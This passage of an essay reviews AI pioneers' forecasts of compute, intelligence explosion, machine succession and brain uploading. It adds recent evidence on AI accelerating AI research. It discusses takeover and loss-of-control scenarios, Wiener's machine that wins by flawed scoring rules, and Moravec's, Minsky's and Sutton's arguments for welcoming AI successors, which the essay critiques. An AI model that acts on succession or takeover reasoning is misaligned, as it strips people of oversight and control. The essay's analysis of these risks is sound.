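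The forecast for home computers has also been fairly accurate, at least for speed. After inflation, $1,000 in 1998 was worth nearly $2,000 in 2025. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling the GeForce RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, at a list price of $1,999. Its peak speed is about 105 trillion operations a second, just above Moravec's target, although the price doesn't include the rest of the computer. A recent high-end phone costs roughly $1,000 and can perform a few trillion operations a second, which exceeds his estimate from the 1970s but is only a few percent of his estimate from 1998.

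These operations differ from Moravec's. He used benchmark tests to measure how many instructions a computer executes per second when running ordinary programs. A graphics card's peak speed is the combined rate at which thousands of small circuits add and multiply simultaneously. Edge detection suits such a card because every pixel needs the same calculation, but a program in which each step depends on the last would run far more slowly. A desktop computer's main processor with 16 cores, each completing four instructions per cycle at 5 billion cycles a second, would execute 320 billion instructions a second, about a three-hundredth of Moravec's target. The graphics card is probably the better comparison, since the brain also does many things at once.

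Memory has fallen much further behind. Moravec assumed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, or 100 terabytes, and expected memory to grow at the same rate as speed, as it always had. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about a three-thousandth of that.

### Does large-scale training settle the argument?

Moravec's figure is the speed needed to run a finished program, and producing the program can take far more computation. He recognized this in 1998, when he expected "big computers at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones in robots, to learn from large collections of examples. The manufacturer would then copy the results into any number of cheaper machines. Companies now make language models in much the same way, although he underestimated the scale. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about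 2 × 10^25 operations. A computer with Moravec's 100 trillion operations a second would need more than 6,000 years to do that many, and his factory computer would need more than six years.

Later forecasters also counted the computation needed for training. According to the review *Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra did so in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy and estimated a 50 percent chance of "transformative AI" by 2052. The term means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

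Moravec predicted the method less accurately. In 1991 he listed neural networks and massive parallelism among the "well publicized fads" of the previous decade, and he expected the first widely useful robots to have "quite conventional computers". Today's leading AI systems are neural networks that run on massively parallel chips.

The record supports McCarthy's doubt about the ideas of 1976. A billion PDP-10s would run 10^15 instructions a second, and large data centers passed that speed long ago, but nobody has built a human-level machine by running the symbolic programs of the 1970s faster. Researchers also had to find better ways to design and train networks. These new ideas came partly from the new hardware, because some researchers needed fast computers to find out which designs worked, as Moravec had argued.

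McCarthy's claim that the computers of the 1970s were already sufficient looks much less likely. A PDP-10 had about 1.2 megabytes of main memory, roughly enough for the text of two novels and about a hundredth of what Turing thought the imitation game would require. No known program with a broad knowledge of language and the world comes close to fitting in that much memory. Someone may yet write a far more compact one, so the claim has not been refuted, but half a century of work has given little reason to expect it.

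McCarthy also believed that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to match a person, its programmers do not understand the mental processes involved. This fairly describes neural networks, whose designers often cannot explain how they reach an answer. But he was wrong to expect that programmers would need this understanding before computers could match people. In 2007 he called the poor play of Go programs a "scandalous weakness" and blamed it on a missing mechanism: people mentally divide the board into parts, study each part, and then consider how the parts affect one another. Nine years later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol after learning from millions of positions on powerful hardware, though its programmers had never written that mechanism into it.

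## Why did they think machines would overtake people, and did they welcome it?

Moravec calculated when computers would match the brain, but several of the pioneers expected machines to keep improving after that. Turing, Good and Moravec each gave a different argument for this. Turing thought people would feel humbled, Good was unsure whether the result would be wonderful or terrible, and Moravec and Minsky looked forward to it.

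### Turing and Samuel Butler

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion program The '51 Society, assumed for the sake of argument that people could build thinking machines and asked what would happen next. His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. A thinking machine would learn from experience.
2. It would not die, so it could keep everything it learned.
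3. Machines could talk to each other and sharpen their wits.
4. They would therefore soon "outstrip our feeble powers".
5. At some stage, people should expect the machines to take control.

The first four steps are plausible. A person spends about twenty years learning what the previous generation knew, while a machine could copy all its knowledge to another in minutes. But people also pool what they know, through books and schools, and neither a long memory nor a long life makes anyone a good thinker. The argument works only if the machines can already think about as well as people, which Turing had assumed.

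The fifth step doesn't follow from the fourth, because the cleverest people are not usually in charge. Turing did not explain this step further, but said the machines would take control in the way described in *Erewhon*, an 1872 novel by the English writer Samuel Butler.

Butler had first raised the idea in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter he sent to The Press in Christchurch in 1863, while farming sheep in New Zealand. He observed that machines were developing much faster than animals or plants ever had, and concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Machines would treat people well because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. Butler ended the letter, which he signed "Cellarius", by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this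 was impossible, people were already slaves.

In the novel, a traveler finds a country that destroyed most of its machines after a scholar published a treatise against them. In the chapter *The Book of the Machines*, the scholar says he fears how fast machines are changing, not any existing machine. In *The Machines*, he explains how machines could take over without a fight. Steam power had allowed the population to grow, so suddenly removing steam power would be like doubling the population without any more food. People would also accept each step toward dependence because it gave them cheaper food and clothing.

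*Erewhon* is a satire, but it explains better than Turing does how people might lose control. They would come to depend on machines, and the machines would not have to want power. Dependence alone is not enough, since a city depends on its sewers without being governed by them. People would lose control only if the machines they depended on also made decisions that people could not check or reverse, as Turing's clever machines would.

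Turing did not celebrate this future or try to prevent it. In another BBC talk in May 1951, he said that even if people kept the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He thought the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. In the talk for The '51 Society, he joked that intellectuals would be wrong to fear for their jobs, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying.

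### Good's intelligence explosion

Good's 1965 argument is more precise:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

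The third step is hard to dispute. If people managed to design the first ultraintelligent machine, something much better at design should be able to improve on it. Good also dealt with two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. The second objection came from a science fiction story he had read, in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. Good pointed out that the machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

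The fourth step is weaker because, although the first machine could design a better one, Good did not show how much better it would be or how long the work would take. Designers usually make the easy improvements first, so each further improvement may be harder than the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* treats this as a question of how much more intelligence comes from using intelligence to build smarter machines, and calls it an open problem.

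For example, suppose a machine needs 12 months to design a successor that does design work twice as fast. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, the successor will finish it in 9 months, because it works at double speed. If the next doubling takes three times as much, the successor will need 18 months.

| Doubling | Design speed afterward | Time if the work grows 1.5 times | Time if the work grows 3 times |
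|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 times the original | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 4 times | 9 months | 18 months |
| Third | 8 times | 6.8 months | 27 months |
| Fourth | 16 times | 5.1 months | 40.5 months |
| Fifth | 32 times | 3.8 months | 60.8 months |
| Total | | about 3 years | about 13 years |

In theory, the faster process would complete infinitely many doublings within four years, so a shortage of something such as electricity or chips would have to stop it. In the slower one, machines keep getting better, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If the work needed for each doubling were twice that of the last, every doubling would take exactly 12 months. Good gave no reason to expect the work to grow more slowly than that.

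Faster thinking also doesn't speed up everything. Suppose a research project takes five months of work by researchers and three months of waiting for computers to finish experiments. Researchers who worked five times as fast would complete it in four months instead of eight, so progress would double. But even infinitely fast researchers would need three months, unless they found a way to run fewer experiments.

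Estimates of this effect differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making research labor five times as fast would roughly double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had estimated that doubling the pace this way would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or around fortyfold. Redwood Research thinks a gain that large would speed up progress by much more than a factor of two.

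### Good's proviso

Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. Good (1959) had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", but he did not say how.

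Good's proviso is also circular, because people relying on the machine to tell them how to control it would need to know its advice was honest before they had any control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good's argument in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* and accepted the idea of an intelligence explosion. But he thought such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

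Good began his article by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine might do that much harm instead. He worried that people might become redundant, and asked whether a machine could feel pain and whether it would be right to dismantle one when it became obsolete.

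Good became more pessimistic later. In *Our Final Invention* (2013), James Barrat quotes a 1998 autobiographical note in which Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Good imagined the process starting with a machine that surpassed people at everything. AI systems have begun to help build their successors before reaching that point, so there is now some evidence about how strong the effect is.

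*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's estimate for August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people still supervised it. The rise is striking, but it doesn't show that the work got faster. If Claude led a quarter of the projects and they took as long as before, the next model would arrive no sooner.

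Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Another Anthropic experiment is more relevant to Good's argument, because deciding what to investigate is harder than reproducing research. It compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026.

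The most direct evidence about speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and answers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of it.

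The size of the acceleration is quite uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main measurement as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks produced figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Outsiders cannot easily check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

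METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the modern name for Good's process. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. The lack of diminishing returns so far is evidence against the slower process in the table. But the two processes look identical during the first step, so we cannot tell from one doubling of the pace which of them is under way. Good was right that machines could speed up the design of better machines, but it is still unknown whether the effect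 will keep growing without people.

### Moravec's competition argument

In the 1978 version of his essay on computing power, Moravec argued that machines would displace people even if they were only as clever as people. His argument is about economics:

1. Machines that matched people would be cheaper to produce and maintain, and could live in space without air, gravity or protection from radiation.
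2. Communities with a higher share of machines would therefore grow faster.
3. The societies that grow fastest eventually dominate.
4. The ratio of people to machines would therefore approach zero.

Moravec expected the first societies in space to include both people and machines. As the machines improved themselves, the people would increasingly become a "parasitic drag". A descendant of human culture, "but not our genes", would inherit the universe.

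Simon's principle of comparative advantage implies that people can do useful work even if machines are better at everything, but it doesn't guarantee them a living. If a firm can build another machine for less than it costs to feed a worker, it has no reason to keep the worker. Simon's forecast of continued employment depended on machines remaining scarce, but Moravec expected them to become extremely cheap.

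The number of people can grow even as their share of the population shrinks. Suppose a solar system contains a million people and a million machines, and that the people double every 50 years and the machines every five. After a century, there would be four million people and about a trillion machines, so people would make up only about one in 250,000 of the population.

Supporting people would also take little of the machines' effort. If the machines spent a thousandth of their effort on it, 250 machines would be working for each person. A society that did this would grow only slightly more slowly than one that did not. Moravec's third step would threaten people's survival only if competition was so fierce that even this small diversion of effort was fatal, or if rivals attacked the slower society. Otherwise, people's fate would depend mainly on what the machines, or whoever controlled them,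 wanted.

### Machines as children

Moravec wrote that the end of human dominance "may not be as bad as it sounds". He thought the machines could, and for their own good probably should, preserve everything people consider important, including the information in human minds and genes. They could even re-create a human community if there was ever a reason to. He also thought that because people are mortal, they can hope to live on only through their children and their culture, and so should be happy for that culture to become as capable as possible.

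He also argued that holding it back would be suicidal in the long run. A deadly virus, a large asteroid or some other disaster would come sooner or later, and more capable descendants would have a better chance of dealing with it. For "the egomaniacs among us", he proposed that they join the machines by moving their minds into computers.

Minsky (1994) answered the question in his title, *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, with "Yes, but they will be our children." He also adopted Moravec's phrase "mind children". He saw little sense in separating "us" from "them", because he expected people to become machines themselves by replacing their body parts and eventually their brains. He wrote that human minds exist because of the lives and deaths of every creature in the history of evolution, and that people had a duty to keep this from ending in "meaningless waste".

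Edward Fredkin, who directed MIT's main computing laboratory in the early 1970s, told the BBC that there were three great events in history: the creation of the universe, the appearance of life and the appearance of artificial intelligence. He regarded AI as the next step in evolution. That may be a fair description, but it is not a reason to welcome AI, because evolution also produces parasites, and what comes later is not necessarily better.

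Moravec's comparison of machines to children is more persuasive, but a parent's death is very different from humanity's extinction. Parents accept that their children will outlive them partly because parents are going to die anyway. Humanity has no fixed lifespan, and it can have human children as well as mechanical ones. The asteroid argument is a good reason to have robust descendants in space, but not for people to disappear, since those descendants would provide the same insurance if people still lived on Earth.

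Minsky's rejection of "us" and "them" treats two different cases as one. Someone who gradually becomes a machine might still be the same person, but a robot that an engineer builds from scratch was never human. Butler had anticipated the difficulty in *Erewhon*, where a rival scholar defends machines as extra limbs. The scholar says that a man digging with a spade has simply lengthened his forearm. That argument works for a spade because somebody is holding it, but Good's machine could go on designing its successors after everyone had died.

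Minsky recognized some of the difficulties himself. He asked how many mind children people should make, what they should know, and who should decide what they were like, but he didn't answer these questions.

### Wiener on purposes

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he considered machines that learn and act too fast for people to interfere. Before starting one, he wrote, people had better be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

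His example was a machine that played war games to learn how to fight a nuclear war. It would learn to win by whatever scoring rules its designers had chosen. If those rules left out something the designers cared about, the machine might adopt a strategy that won on points but destroyed the country. By the time anyone noticed the mistake, it might be too late to correct it.

Samuel, whose checkers program Wiener had discussed, replied in the same journal that year. He said that a machine has no will of its own and produces only what people have put into it. This does not really answer Wiener, whose machine is dangerous because it does exactly what its designers told it to do, even when that differs from what they wanted.

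Wiener's warning also applies to mind children. Moravec thought the machines would preserve what people consider important, partly because doing so would benefit the machines. But if their purposes were only a rough copy of human ones, they might preserve the wrong things. A machine whose purpose was to keep a record of human culture could do so perfectly after the last person had died. Moravec would probably have accepted that outcome, but many people would not.

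### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected on moral grounds in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning a person's statements into questions. If someone typed that they were unhappy, it might ask whether they had come because they were unhappy. He was alarmed that people confided in such a simple program and that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automated therapy.

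Weizenbaum argued that people should not give computers certain tasks, even if computers could perform them. He thought people learn what love, loss and trust mean by having human bodies, depending on their parents and knowing that they will die. A computer would have a different history, so even a great intelligence in a computer would always be alien to human concerns. It should therefore not act as a judge or a therapist, or do anything else that demands wisdom. According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy had once asked what judges know that people cannot tell a computer, and thought the answer was "nothing".

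McCarthy called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent" in a review. But the book shows that the case for mind children assumes people can pass on what matters about them to machines. Moravec and Minsky cared about passing on knowledge and ability, while Weizenbaum thought much of what matters about people comes from their way of life and cannot be passed on to something that lives differently.

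Today's language models complicate Weizenbaum's argument because they are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including far more about grief than any person has read. This makes them less alien than he expected, at least in what they can say, but they still have not lost anybody. His objection depends on whether a judge or therapist needs to have had such experiences or only to understand them, and better technology will not settle that question.

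### Bill Joy's proposal

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, challenged Moravec in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an article in *Wired* in April 2000. Unlike Weizenbaum, he took the forecasts seriously. He expected computers to be powerful enough for intelligent robots by about 2030, and the future that Moravec and other enthusiasts described had frightened him.

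Joy worried mainly about things that can copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but a robot, an engineered germ or a microscopic machine might multiply out of control. He also thought small groups could make such things, because doing so would take knowledge more than rare materials or large factories. The idea of moving human minds into machines did not reassure him, because he thought it much more likely that "the robots would in no sense be our children" and that humanity would be lost in the process.

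Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant no longer developing the most dangerous technologies or pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. The country in *Erewhon* had done something similar by destroying its machines. One difficulty is that a country that gave up the research might fall behind one that continued in secret. Joy compared the task to enforcing the treaties on biological and chemical weapons and said that it would require inspections. But those treaties had been hard to enforce, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons program after signing one.

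### Succession in 2025 and 2026

The best-known defender of succession today is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta. He helped to develop reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and shared the 2024 Turing Award for this work. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave this argument:

1. Nobody speaks for all of humanity or can decide how the world should be run.
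2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.
5. It is therefore "inevitable" that AI, or people augmented by it, will succeed ordinary humans.

The fourth step has the same gap as Turing's argument, because intelligence and power do not always go together. Competition between countries and companies makes the step more plausible, since those that hand decisions to better machines may defeat those that do not. But then the argument depends heavily on the first step, because if the main competitors could agree on limits, they would not be forced to give up control.

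Sutton also thinks people should welcome the change. He said they should be proud of bringing about a "great transition in the universe", from things that reproduce to things that someone designs. He told Patel that people could choose to see the machines as their offspring and celebrate them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that kinship is not enough, because people would worry if they expected the next generation to be Nazis, even though the Nazis were human. This is a good answer to the idea of mind children, because what the successors would do matters more than what people call them.

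Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who organized a gathering on the subject in San Francisco in June 2025, sets such a condition. He wants people to build only a "worthy successor", by which he means an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it, instead of humanity, determine the future of life. His position is more careful than Sutton's, but people would have to recognize a worthy successor before giving it power, and an unworthy one might have good reason to appear worthy.

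Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has reversed the family metaphor by casting AI as the mother. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that the only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, so he wanted developers to give AI something like maternal instincts. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. Nobody knows how to build such instincts, so this is more a goal than a plan. Hinton expects machines to become smarter than people, but he clearly does not want them to replace people.

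In October 2025 Hinton and thousands of others signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, or AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. They wanted the ban to last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Their concerns included the loss of human control and human extinction. The signatories left open whether machines should ever surpass people, but they rejected Sutton's view that nobody could decide the matter.

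Anthropic took a similar but weaker position in its 2026 essay. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, the company thinks the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI development so that society and safety research can keep up. It also warns that if AI systems began improving themselves without human help, rare faults could accumulate until people lost control. It continues to build such systems, and wants any pause to let companies and countries verify that their rivals had stopped too.

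Mowshowitz is more alarmed. He thinks full self-improvement will probably kill everyone if it arrives as soon as the METR estimates suggest it could. But he says it doesn't have to happen: "We could stop the labs. The labs could choose to stop."

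## How did they propose to replace the brain, and how far has the technology come?

Moravec and Minsky thought people could keep up with intelligent machines by becoming machines themselves. Moravec imagined a surgeon gradually moving a mind into a computer while the patient stays awake. Minsky expected engineers to build artificial brains atom by atom. Either method would require a detailed record of what each part of a particular brain does, and nobody has yet obtained such a record, even for a fly.

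### Moravec's operation

In the 1978 version of his essay on computing power, Moravec described an operation that went roughly like this:

1. The patient lies in an operating theater, fully conscious, with a local anesthetic in the skull. Next to the patient is a computer powerful enough to match a human brain, with no program to run.
2. The surgeon, probably a machine, opens the skull, picks a clump of about 100 neurons near the surface, and scans its structure and chemistry without damaging it.
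3. The surgeon writes a program that simulates the clump and starts it on a small part of the computer.
4. Very fine wires at the edges of the clump give the program the same inputs as the neurons, so that the surgeon and the patient can check how accurate it is.
5. The surgeon inserts tiny relays between the clump and the rest of the brain. They pass on the clump's signals at first, but can switch to the program's signals instead.
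6. The patient presses a button that works the relays, releases it and presses it again. "There should be no difference."
7. When the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the new connection permanent, removes the clump and starts on the next one.

At the end the skull is empty, and the surgeon replaces the patient's senses and muscles with better ones. The patient never loses consciousness or even a train of thought, although this doesn't settle whether the result is still the same person. Moravec offered the details only to illustrate how someone might do it.

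The patient could then turn a control from "slow" to "fast" and think a thousand times faster. Moravec also expected people to store copies of themselves on magnetic tape, travel to the moon by radio, and exchange memories and skills. He recommended the operation to egomaniacs, but he thought people would borrow so much from each other that they would gradually lose their individuality and become a "community mind".

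Moravec (1989) rejected two simpler options in *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*. Genetic engineers might design better brains, but these would still be made of protein, which tolerates little heat or radiation, and of neurons that switch fewer than a thousand times a second. A surgeon might move a human brain into a robot body, but the brain's intelligence would be as limited as before.

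The robot surgeon in *Mind Children* works on a whole layer of tissue instead of a clump, as it did in the 1978 version. It lays a hand packed with microscopic machinery on the brain and measures the chemistry and electrical signals of the tissue beneath. It uses these measurements and a thorough knowledge of how human brains work to write a program that models the tissue. A screen shows any differences between the program's signals and the tissue's, and the surgeon adjusts the program until the two nearly match. When the patient presses the button, electrodes in the hand, rather than relays, override the neurons' signals with the program's. The surgeon then removes the layer, and the hand sinks a fraction of a millimeter deeper. At the end the surgeon lifts the hand out, the old body "goes into spasms and dies", and the patient wakes up in a new one.

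### Would the button test work?

In the first version, the surgeon would have to replace about 860 million clumps, because a human brain has about 86 billion neurons (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). At one clump a minute, this would take more than 1,600 years. To finish in a day, the surgeon would have to replace about 10,000 clumps a second, and the patient could test only a tiny sample of them.

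Each clump would also need many wires. The neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain, has about 16 billion neurons and 164 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. That is about 10,000 synapses per neuron, or a million for a clump of 100. Nearly all of them must connect the clump to neurons outside it, because 100 neurons can form only 9,900 sender-receiver pairs among themselves.

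Working in layers reduces the number of steps but doesn't solve the wiring problem. *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure* (Strout, 1994) describes a version in which the surgeon's hand branches into billions of microscopic fingers that also have to close off blood vessels as they go. Strout called this a "neat idea" but wrote that "the complications here boggle the mind."

The button is a poor test even if the surgeon can connect everything. Switching off 100 of the brain's 86 billion neurons would probably make no difference the patient could feel, so a program that did nothing might pass. By the time the patient noticed something was wrong, the surgeon might have thrown away millions of clumps.

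Moravec also proposed comparing the signals directly, which is a much better test, but it covers only what the tissue does during the comparison. Synapses change as people learn, often over days or years. A program could match a clump of tissue perfectly for an hour and then fail to change as the tissue would have. The patient might keep every old memory after the operation but be unable to form new ones.

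### Minsky's replacement brain

In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky began by arguing that biology could not keep people alive indefinitely. Natural selection favors animals that have many descendants, but it does little to keep them alive once their young can manage alone. Thousands of chemical processes in every cell make random mistakes. The body corrects many of them, but it has no catalogue of which cells belong where, so it cannot check itself for larger faults. A computer can easily check itself by keeping a spare copy of its most important programs.

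Minsky thought evolution could not have produced such a catalogue because perfect error correction would stop mutation, and species could then no longer adapt. But children inherit mutations only through eggs and sperm, so a species could repair all its other cells perfectly and still evolve. His evidence about lifespans was also weaker than he thought. He wrote that human lives seemed to end sharply near 115 years, but Jeanne Calment of France was already 119 when the article appeared, and she lived to 122. He knew of no animal that had reached 200, but biologists have since dated a clam to 507. His argument makes it unlikely that human bodies will ever maintain themselves for centuries, but it doesn't rule out doctors maintaining them that long.

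Minsky expected surgeons to replace hearts, muscles and other organs, but saw that a brain transplant would not work, because the recipient would lose the knowledge and mental processes that made them who they were. He thought surgeons might instead replace worn-out parts of the brain with fetal cells grown in a laboratory. These cells would contain no memories, but he guessed that the brain stores each piece of knowledge in several places, so the remaining parts could retrain the new tissue.

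He considered this only a partial solution because brains would still be slow and limited. He proposed that engineers first add artificial accessories to the brain, perhaps connecting them through millions of tiny electrodes in the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibers that joins the brain's two halves. Eventually they would replace every part of the brain.

To make a replacement, engineers would need to know how each synapse affects the cells it joins and how it responds to hormones and other nearby chemicals. Minsky thought they could ignore most of the finer detail and copy just enough of each part to produce "its important effects on other parts". He reasoned that a brain that depended on every detail of its smallest parts could not work, because those details vary constantly.

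This is a good reason to think a copy need not be perfect, but it shows only that brains tolerate small, random variations, not that an engineer can leave out a whole type of process. For example, people can lose many of the cells that release the chemical dopamine without symptoms, but losing most of them causes Parkinson's disease. Zanichelli and colleagues say that which biological details matter is a central, unresolved question. Candidates include particular proteins, direct electrical connections between neurons, and the glial cells that surround and support neurons. Minsky was probably right that many details don't matter, but he gave no way to tell which ones.

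### Do Minsky's figures add up?

Minsky supported the proposal with several calculations. His arithmetic is correct, but each result depends on an assumption that he did little to defend.

| Minsky's claim | Result of the calculation | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A million machines that each build 1,000 parts a second need only minutes to build a trillion parts | 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes | A machine can build and place a part in a thousandth of a second |
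| If a machine takes a week to copy itself, there will be a billion in less than a year | 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, after 30 weeks | Every copy keeps working and has enough energy and materials |
| A person who learns 2 bits a second, 12 hours a day, for 100 years stores about 3 billion bits | About 3.2 billion bits, or 394 megabytes | Recall tests measure everything a brain stores |
| To a mind a million times faster than ours, half a minute might seem as long as a year | 30 million seconds, or 347 days | Thought speeds up as much as the components do |

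The first calculation uses a trillion parts, but elsewhere in the article Minsky says the brain has about a hundred trillion synapses. If each synapse needs its own part, the job takes 28 hours instead of 17 minutes, which would hardly matter. The speed of the machines matters much more. A part a hundred atoms on each side contains a million atoms, so a machine that built a thousand such parts a second by placing single atoms would have to place a billion atoms a second. The fastest natural comparison is probably the ribosome, which assembles proteins in living cells by adding up to about 20 amino acids a second, or a few hundred atoms.

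The weekly doubling is more plausible than it sounds, since some bacteria copy themselves in less than an hour. But bacteria soon run out of food, and Minsky's machines would need a steady supply of the right materials. Someone would also have to build the first machine, which is the hardest step.

The memory estimate comes from Thomas Landauer of Bell Communications Research. He reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, and were then tested on what they remembered. They never learned more than about two bits a second for long. At that rate, a person would need at least four years to memorize the works of Shakespeare, which Minsky put at 130 million bits. Minsky concluded that a lifetime of memories would fit on a compact disc and, someday, in a package the size of a pea.

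Recall tests measure only what people can show the researcher. Someone learning to ski makes many small changes in balance and timing that no question about a list of words would detect. Minsky admitted that nobody had a good estimate for skills such as skiing or painting, but he saw no reason why they should need more storage. A replacement brain would also have to see, speak and reason, and some of the wiring for this comes from genes rather than experience. If each synapse stored just one bit, a hundred trillion synapses would hold about 30,000 times Landauer's figure of three billion bits. The true amount is unknown, but Landauer's figure is a reasonable estimate only of the facts a person could recall, which are a small part of what an engineer would have to copy.

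Minsky based his proposed speed on the fact that events in computer chips already happened millions of times faster than events in brain cells. But simulating one event in a brain cell may take many steps on a chip, and Moravec claimed only a thousandfold speedup. Heat is another problem. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so an artificial one that used the same energy for each operation and ran a million times as fast would need 20 megawatts. Minsky's replacement would have to use far less energy per operation than a brain or be much larger than a head.

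### Mapping the wiring

Moravec's surgeon could scan living tissue without harming it, but nobody can yet do this in enough detail to see how neurons connect. To make a wiring map, or connectome, researchers chemically preserve a brain after death, cut it into slices often tens of nanometers thick, and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

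Complete brain maps exist only for small animals. The largest covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with about 166,000 neurons. In *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) credit the map to the Janelia research campus in Virginia, Google and other partners. Researchers have imaged the whole brains of young zebrafish, which have about 100,000 neurons, but are still correcting the maps.

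The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue covers one cubic millimeter of the visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had checked and corrected about 1,700 axons, the long fibers that carry a neuron's output.

The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimeter, or 0.00007 percent of a brain, and came from a patient having surgery for epilepsy. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the images take up 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes). Software identified about 16,000 cells, but experts needed more than three and a half hours to correct each neuron, and the first release included only 104 corrected cells. At that pace, about 150 million people would have to work full time for a year to correct all 86 billion neurons in a brain.

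Human proofreading is also the main expense. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, of the cost of mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and require 20 electron microscopes for about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

Better software could greatly reduce the total. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the newest AI methods make so few errors that proofreading a cubic millimeter costs about as much as imaging it. If this held for a whole mouse brain, the map would cost around half a billion dollars. A human brain is roughly 3,000 times as large, so imaging alone would still cost $600 billion to $900 billion at the Wellcome Trust's rate. The uncompressed images would take up at least two zettabytes, enough to fill two billion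 one-terabyte drives.

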